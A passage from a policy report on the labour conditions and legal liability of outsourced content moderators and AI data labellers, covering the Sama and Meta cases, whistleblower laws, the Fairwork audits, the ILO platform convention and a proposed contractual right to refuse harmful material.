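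Even a small payment could take years. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the liquidator of Banda Homes, an unrelated property company, was still calling creditors' meetings five years after the case began. A judgment against Meta would not guarantee quick payment either, because the moderators might have to ask an American or Irish court to enforce it.

The Oversight Lab, a human rights group that monitors technology companies in Africa, wants compensation for the workers and stricter regulation of outsourcing. It argues that the current system leaves workers chasing a contractor while a larger company benefits (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). Clients could reduce this problem by requiring each vendor to hold insurance or set aside money for later claims.

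### Kenya's plan to protect clients

Kenya's government has moved in the opposite direction with the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill of 2024, which would make an outsourcing company, not its client, responsible for claims by the company's workers. In December 2024 President William Ruto said Kenya had changed the law so that nobody could take such clients to court again, but the bill had not yet passed.

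The argument for the bill is that clients will send more work to Kenya if they know they won't have to answer for a vendor's mistakes. More jobs would bring benefits, as the trial of Sama's training and job programmes showed. A clear rule would also save both sides years of argument about who employed the workers. Gathimba, who supports the Ethiopian claimants, thinks the government's desire for outsourcing jobs has effectively put it on Meta's side.

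Sama's liquidation is a strong argument against shielding clients completely from liability. Under the bill, workers could bring a claim only against the vendor, even if it had no money and the client had controlled the work that injured them. Parliament could limit the protection to clients whose vendors carry enough insurance, which would give clients certainty without leaving injured workers uncompensated.

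The bill might not end the existing cases. New laws usually don't change who is liable for past events, and the moderators rely on constitutional rights, which an ordinary law can't remove. The Ethiopian petition concerns people harmed by posts, so a rule about a vendor's employees should not affect it.

### AI contractors' lawsuits

Most of the known lawsuits by AI contractors are against vendors and concern whether the workers are anyone's employees at all. Two lawsuits filed against Scale AI in December 2024 and January 2025 allege that it wrongly treated workers as independent contractors and underpaid them. A May 2025 lawsuit accuses Surge AI, another large supplier of training data, of misclassifying its workers and not paying them for training. Both companies deny wrongdoing.

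California's strict test treats a worker as an employee, with some exemptions, unless the company can show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent business doing the same kind of work. The second condition looks difficult to meet for a company that sells labelled data, because labelling is its usual business. Workers who won would gain rights such as a minimum wage and overtime pay, but against the vendor rather than the AI company that uses the labels.

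A third case against Scale, also from January 2025, is more like the moderators' claims. Six workers allege that writing and reviewing prompts about violence and abuse harmed them psychologically, and that Scale misled them about the work. Scale replied that workers got advance notice of sensitive material, could opt out at any time and had access to wellness programmes. The opt-out claim conflicts with the rule in Scale's leaked documents against opting out of an assigned category, unless the rules differed between projects or "opting out" meant leaving the project.

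The class actions that followed the Mercor breach rely on labour as well as privacy laws, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an AI-generated summary. They mostly concern how Mercor treated its workers' data, so they are unlikely to settle who is responsible for distressing work.

Contractors have good reasons to sue the vendor first. Many do not know which AI company their work is for, and the vendor sets their pay. Gig platforms' terms often require private arbitration and forbid group claims, so a dispute may never reach a court. Meta owns 49% of Scale, but shareholders are not usually responsible for a company's debts.

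Outsourced workers could still argue that an AI company controls their work, as moderators have argued against Meta. The company may write the labelling instructions, choose the software and reject work it dislikes. It would have a stronger defence if the vendor served many clients and used its own methods, as a specialist testing firm might.

### Whether AI laws protect vendor staff who report dangers

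A vendor's staff may see a danger that the client has missed or wants to ignore. For example, a red teamer might find that a model helps people make a weapon, and a manager might then say that the client doesn't want the result in the final report. A red teamer who reported the finding outside the company could break a non-disclosure agreement and lose their job. Recent AI laws in California, New York and the European Union protect people in this position to very different degrees.

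California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's rules for developers. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Independent contractors on a gig platform are not employees, so they aren't covered. A vendor's salaried red teamer might argue that they are covered because the law doesn't specify which company must employ them. But lawmakers weakened that argument when they removed wording from an earlier version of the bill that expressly included contractors and subcontractors.

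The danger also has to be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A report that a filter misses threats in Amharic would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects a vendor's employees who report violations of the law, but many dangerous faults in an AI model break no law.

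New York's RAISE Act also sets safety rules for developers of frontier models. As signed in December 2025, it had no whistleblower protection, so workers there must rely on the state's general labour law. That law is in some ways better for vendor staff than SB 53, because it covers individual independent contractors as well as employees and protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law.

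Neither state's law deals clearly with a client that punishes the vendor instead of the worker. If an AI company ends a contract after an embarrassing report, the vendor can truthfully tell the red teamer there is no more work.

The European Union's AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects self-employed people and those who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It also protects the companies that whistleblowers work for, and under it the early cancellation of a contract can count as retaliation. A whistleblower who follows the directive's rules can't be held liable for breaking a non-disclosure agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary.

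Even the European protection covers only breaches of the AI Act, and a model can be dangerous without breaching it. Courts don't appear to have decided whether someone in Nairobi who labels data for a company selling AI in Europe could claim this protection. Such a worker would probably need a lawyer in an EU country, and a vendor in Kenya could dismiss them long before a European court heard the case.

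None of these AI laws sets minimum pay or requires counselling for a vendor's workers. An AI company can comply with all of them and still buy labels from a vendor that treats its staff badly, unless employment law or the company's own contract prevents it.

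## Audits, certificates and voluntary standards

A client that wants to avoid vendors who mistreat their workers can look for a certificate, an investor's review or an independent score. Sama had a certificate and an investor's review while its moderators were reporting trauma, and it received an independent score soon afterwards, so its record gives some idea of what these checks catch.

### B Corp certification and investors' reviews

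B Lab, an American non-profit, certified companies as "B Corps" if they scored at least 80 points on an assessment of their social and environmental record and passed a review of their negative effects. It certified Sama in 2020, with 98.5 points, when Sama was already moderating Facebook. B Lab recertified Sama in 2025 with 118.4 points, according to TechArena (2025).

The points cover the whole company, from governance to the environment, so strong results in one area can make up for weak ones in another. A client can't tell from a total of 118.4 whether workers get useful counselling. In 2025 B Lab introduced new standards that replace the total with minimum requirements on each topic.

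The Hill's *Corporate responsibility group reviewing Facebook contractor’s worker treatment* reports that B Lab put Sama's certification under review after TIME's investigation into the treatment of Facebook moderators. B Lab does not appear to have published a conclusion. Sistema B's *Public Complaint Process*, from B Lab's Latin American partner, excludes cases that are before a court and accusations without a formal resolution. Under that rule, B Lab would not consider the Nairobi moderators' complaints until their court cases ended. A certifier has good reason not to prejudge a lawsuit, but the rule means the most serious allegations can take the longest to affect a certificate.

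Development funders mostly wanted to know whether Sama's jobs raised incomes. The Rockefeller Foundation gave Sama about $1.6 million between 2009 and 2015, according to *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026). Sama's early evidence was weak, as a 2016 audit found that only 32% of the former workers it sampled had completed the follow-up survey. The later randomised trial provided far better evidence on income but did not measure trauma.

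The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, considered buying up to $10 million of Sama's shares, mainly to help it expand in Uganda. According to IFC's *Environmental & Social Review Summary* (2022), IFC staff visited sites in Kampala, Gulu and Nairobi over three days in September 2022, four months after Daniel Motaung sued Sama and Meta. They met the chief executive and other managers, read policies and audit reports, and interviewed health and safety representatives from Uganda and Kenya. But they interviewed ordinary employees only in Uganda, although the Facebook moderators worked in Nairobi.

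The review summary lists content moderation among Sama's activities, but its account of what the review covered doesn't mention psychological harm, clients' rules or Sama's dependence on any one client. IFC may have considered trauma under health and safety, and investors usually examine a company's finances separately. IFC's *Summary of Investment Information* (2022) gives 31 March 2023 as the expected date for a board decision. Sama stopped moderating that same day. Both documents mark the project as completed but still describe the investment as one that IFC "is considering".

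Vota, who had recommended this kind of outsourcing in 2011, argues that neither Rockefeller nor IFC properly accounted for the risk of losing a big client. Meta had been buying data labelling from Sama since 2017. When Meta ended the contract in 2026, Sama made 1,108 people redundant, about a third of the workforce it had reported a year earlier. IFC had also expected the project to create jobs in Uganda for women and disadvantaged young people, according to the Early Warning System's *Samasource (IFC-47109)* (2023). By late 2025, however, Sama had only about 300 workers in the country and had left Kampala.

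### What Fairwork found at Sama and Appen

Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, gives vendors a score out of ten. It awards up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and a vendor can earn the second point only if it has earned the first. For pay, the first point requires the minimum wage for all hours worked and the second requires a living wage. Researchers read the vendor's policies, question its managers and interview workers. Outside reviewers then score the evidence independently, and the vendor can submit more evidence before the score becomes final. A vendor may miss a point only because Fairwork could not find enough evidence.

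*Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues, 2023) describes Fairwork's first study of Sama, which Sama invited but did not pay for. Fairwork conducted 46 interviews and contacted some of the workers without Sama's knowledge. Despite its B Corp status, Sama at first appeared to meet none of Fairwork's ten requirements. Workers described unpaid overtime, sexual harassment and one-month contracts that managers could let lapse if someone missed a target. Sama's senior managers said they had not known that one-month contracts were so common.

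Sama then made or promised 24 changes, including pay rises of up to 15% for about 4,000 workers, and Fairwork gave it five points, but the follow-up gave it three (Fairwork, 2025). The lower score does not necessarily mean that conditions got worse, because Fairwork had become stricter about giving credit for promises and could not confirm seven of the 24 changes. Sama had also refused site visits and a company-wide survey, so the researchers recruited 32 workers through other channels.

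Sama lost the living-wage point because its calculation left out the cost of feeding workers' dependants. Workers also told Fairwork that compulsory activities, including wellness sessions, could fall outside their paid hours. Sama changed its overtime policy to count this time, and Fairwork accepted the new policy as enough evidence for the minimum-wage point, though the policy alone does not show whether managers have followed it.

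Fairwork (2025) gave four points to Appen, a vendor founded in Australia, for its centre in the Philippines, where staff label data and moderate explicit material. Fairwork visited the site, surveyed 129 of about 1,400 workers and interviewed 14. Appen made 15 changes, including ten extra days of paid leave a year for moderators, three mental health check-ins a year and an end to screen-monitoring software. On some projects, workers had to log eight hours a day of "tool time", which excluded any pause of more than two minutes. One woman said that annotators going to the toilet asked colleagues to click their mouse for them.

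Appen still got no points for conditions, while Sama got one, partly for revising its policies. Each point depends on a long list of requirements, so a vendor can improve a lot without gaining a point. A client would learn more from the text of these reports than from the scores.

### What the checks missed

| Check on Sama | Exposure to disturbing material | Clients' rules | Dependence on one buyer |
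| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B Lab | Not visible in the score | Not visible in the score | Not visible in the score |
| IFC | Not mentioned in the review's scope | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Fairwork | Policies and workers' accounts, after moderation had ended | Only through their effect on contracts and targets | No requirement |

Fairwork began its visits in April 2023, just after Sama had stopped moderating, so it never scored the work that led to the lawsuits. Journalists and moderators had already exposed the conditions of that work. Fairwork checks whether a vendor protects people from traumatic stress, but it doesn't examine anyone's health. It also doesn't check whether labels are accurate or a client's rules are sensible, so a vendor that pays its team well could score ten out of ten even if the team can't read Tigrinya.

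The reports do show how a client's decisions affect workers. Sama's 2023 promise of longer contracts allowed for clients' rights to end a contract or cut the amount of work. Sama's workers could go unpaid while "on the bench" between contracts, and Appen could put people on unpaid leave when a client sent less work. But Fairwork does not require vendors to limit how much of their business comes from one client. Its second report on Sama came out only months before the redundancies.

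Subcontracting makes vendors harder to score. Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian vendor and B Corp, passes work to charities and small firms in other countries. GPAI (2025) says this makes the company particularly complex to assess.

After criticism in 2022, Sama also set up its own "ethics guild" to review projects before accepting them, and Cant and colleagues report that it turned some down. A review at that stage can prevent harm that the outside checks could at best discover. But a vendor short of work has a strong reason to overrule such a guild.

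### Standards for AI work

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups, published guidelines in 2022 for clients that buy "data enrichment", its term for annotation and similar work. Under the guidelines, clients should pay above the local living wage, try out a task before launching it, choose suitable workers, test their instructions and give workers a way to ask questions. A client can do most of this even when a vendor employs the workers. With a working channel for questions, the labeller at Sama might have got an answer about the story with ambiguous consent.

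In its 2025 protocols for moderators, UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, calls for limits on exposure and targets, and for support that continues for at least 24 months after someone leaves. Appen's counselling stops two weeks after a project ends. Many of the Kenyan moderators were still unwell a year after they stopped, so UNI's period is much closer to what workers may need.

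Fairwork now also certifies clients that write its standards into their contracts with suppliers. A client gets an "Onboard" certificate at the first stage, when Fairwork is still looking for risks, and an "Endorsed" one if a later audit confirms lasting improvements. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore check which one it is.

| Standard | Who must act | What it covers | Who checks | What follows a breach |
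| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partnership on AI guidelines | Clients | Pay, instructions, communication | Clients themselves | No set penalty |
| UNI protocols | Platforms and vendors | Exposure, targets, support | Unions, where employers recognise them | Depends on any collective agreement |
| Fairwork score | Vendors | Ten requirements on working conditions | Fairwork and outside reviewers | A lower published score |
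| Fairwork certificate | Clients | The same principles among suppliers | Fairwork, again after one to two years | No "Endorsed" certificate |
| Anthropic's wellness standards, 2026 | Data work platforms | Wellbeing, alongside a commitment to fair pay | Not stated in its system card | Not stated in its system card |

None of these standards is legally binding on a client unless it has put them in a contract. Fairwork's scores seem to have had the most visible effect, since two vendors changed their policies during the research. But both had agreed to take part, and vendors with more to hide may refuse.

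### The ILO's convention on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, adopted the first binding international standard on platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. Employers had strongly objected to negotiating a new standard, and the first talks in 2025 produced little beyond definitions and scope, according to the labour law blog OnLabor.

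The convention binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second ratification. No country appeared to have ratified it by early December 2026, so it is unlikely to be in force before December 2027. In September, unions in Mauritius were still pressing their government to ratify it, according to BWI's *Mauritius*.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers companies that use automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work, online or in person, whether or not the workers are employees. Gig platforms for annotation should easily fit this definition, but a vendor with salaried staff in an office may not. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* points out that people under similar automated control may therefore have different protections. The convention requires governments to divide responsibility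 between platforms and any intermediaries. Governments could also give safety duties to the AI company that ordered the work, but the convention doesn't require this.

Workers would gain the right to leave a situation that they reasonably believe poses "an imminent and serious danger to their life or health", without "undue consequences". De Stefano, a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, thinks this right should protect online workers from continued exposure to harmful content (*The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, 2026). A court might find it hard to call one more abusive text an imminent danger, because the harm from such content usually builds up over months. The convention's separate duty to prevent occupational disease seems to fit such harm better.

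Its minimum-wage rule covers only employees, and governments only have to consider extending it to the self-employed. The ILO had planned a more detailed Recommendation to guide governments, but RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes the social economy, notes that negotiators ran out of time to finish it.

### A right to refuse that a client can check

A client can act sooner through its own contracts. A contract could let any worker decline a category of harmful material, such as child abuse, at any time and without giving a reason. The vendor would have to find the worker other work within two days or keep them on full pay until it does. It could not consider the refusal when setting targets or deciding whether to renew the worker's contract.

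Appen's moderators try 20 sample tasks before they start and can ask for a transfer later, but Fairwork found that many felt they had little real choice about accepting assignments. Company records showing no refusals would therefore not establish whether moderators were content with their assignments or afraid to refuse them.

The client should therefore start with the vendor's records of who declined what, and what happened to their pay and contracts afterwards. For example, 30 of 200 workers might decline a category over six months. If the vendor later renews the contracts of 15 of those 30 (50%) and 136 of the other 170 (80%), chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The workers who declined might also have been newer or less accurate, so the client should compare them with similar colleagues before accusing the vendor of retaliation.

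An outside organisation should also ask workers in private whether they know about the right and what they think would happen if they used it. It should find some of these workers without the vendor's help, as Fairwork did at Sama. If a third expect to lose their jobs for using the right, the clause is failing even if the records look perfect. The client could then hold back part of its fee until the vendor fixes the problem, since cancelling the contract would punish the workers too.

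### Vendors' objections

The obvious objection to this clause is cost. Appen says it tries to move people to another project when theirs ends, but can't guarantee this because there may be no other project. Under the clause, it would sometimes have to pay people while they wait for work.

That need not be expensive. Suppose a project needs 100 people for 26 weeks at 45 hours a week, and the client pays the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama. The work costs about $1.46 million. If 12 others decline the material and each waits a week on full pay, this adds $6,750, or about 0.5%, to the client's bill. If each waits a month, it adds about 2%. Training replacements would also add to the cost, but the client could cover both in the price it pays. If it doesn't, the vendor has a reason to discourage refusals.

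Appen argued that a published living wage for the Philippines should apply to a whole family, which may have more than one earner. The research group that calculates the figure told Fairwork to apply it to each worker, because nobody can estimate how many earners each family has. A client can avoid this argument by specifying a wage in the contract and paying enough to cover it.

Vendors can also object that inspectors might see clients' secrets, and the breach at Mercor shows the risk is real. But an inspector checking this clause needs only dates, categories, pay and contract records, not the prompts. Fairwork's visits to Appen and, in 2023, to Sama show that vendors can let researchers in when they want to.

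Workers' privacy is a better reason for care, because a refusal to read about sexual abuse may reveal something about a person's past. The outside organisation should keep the individual records and give the client only totals, leaving out any group so small that someone in it could be identified.
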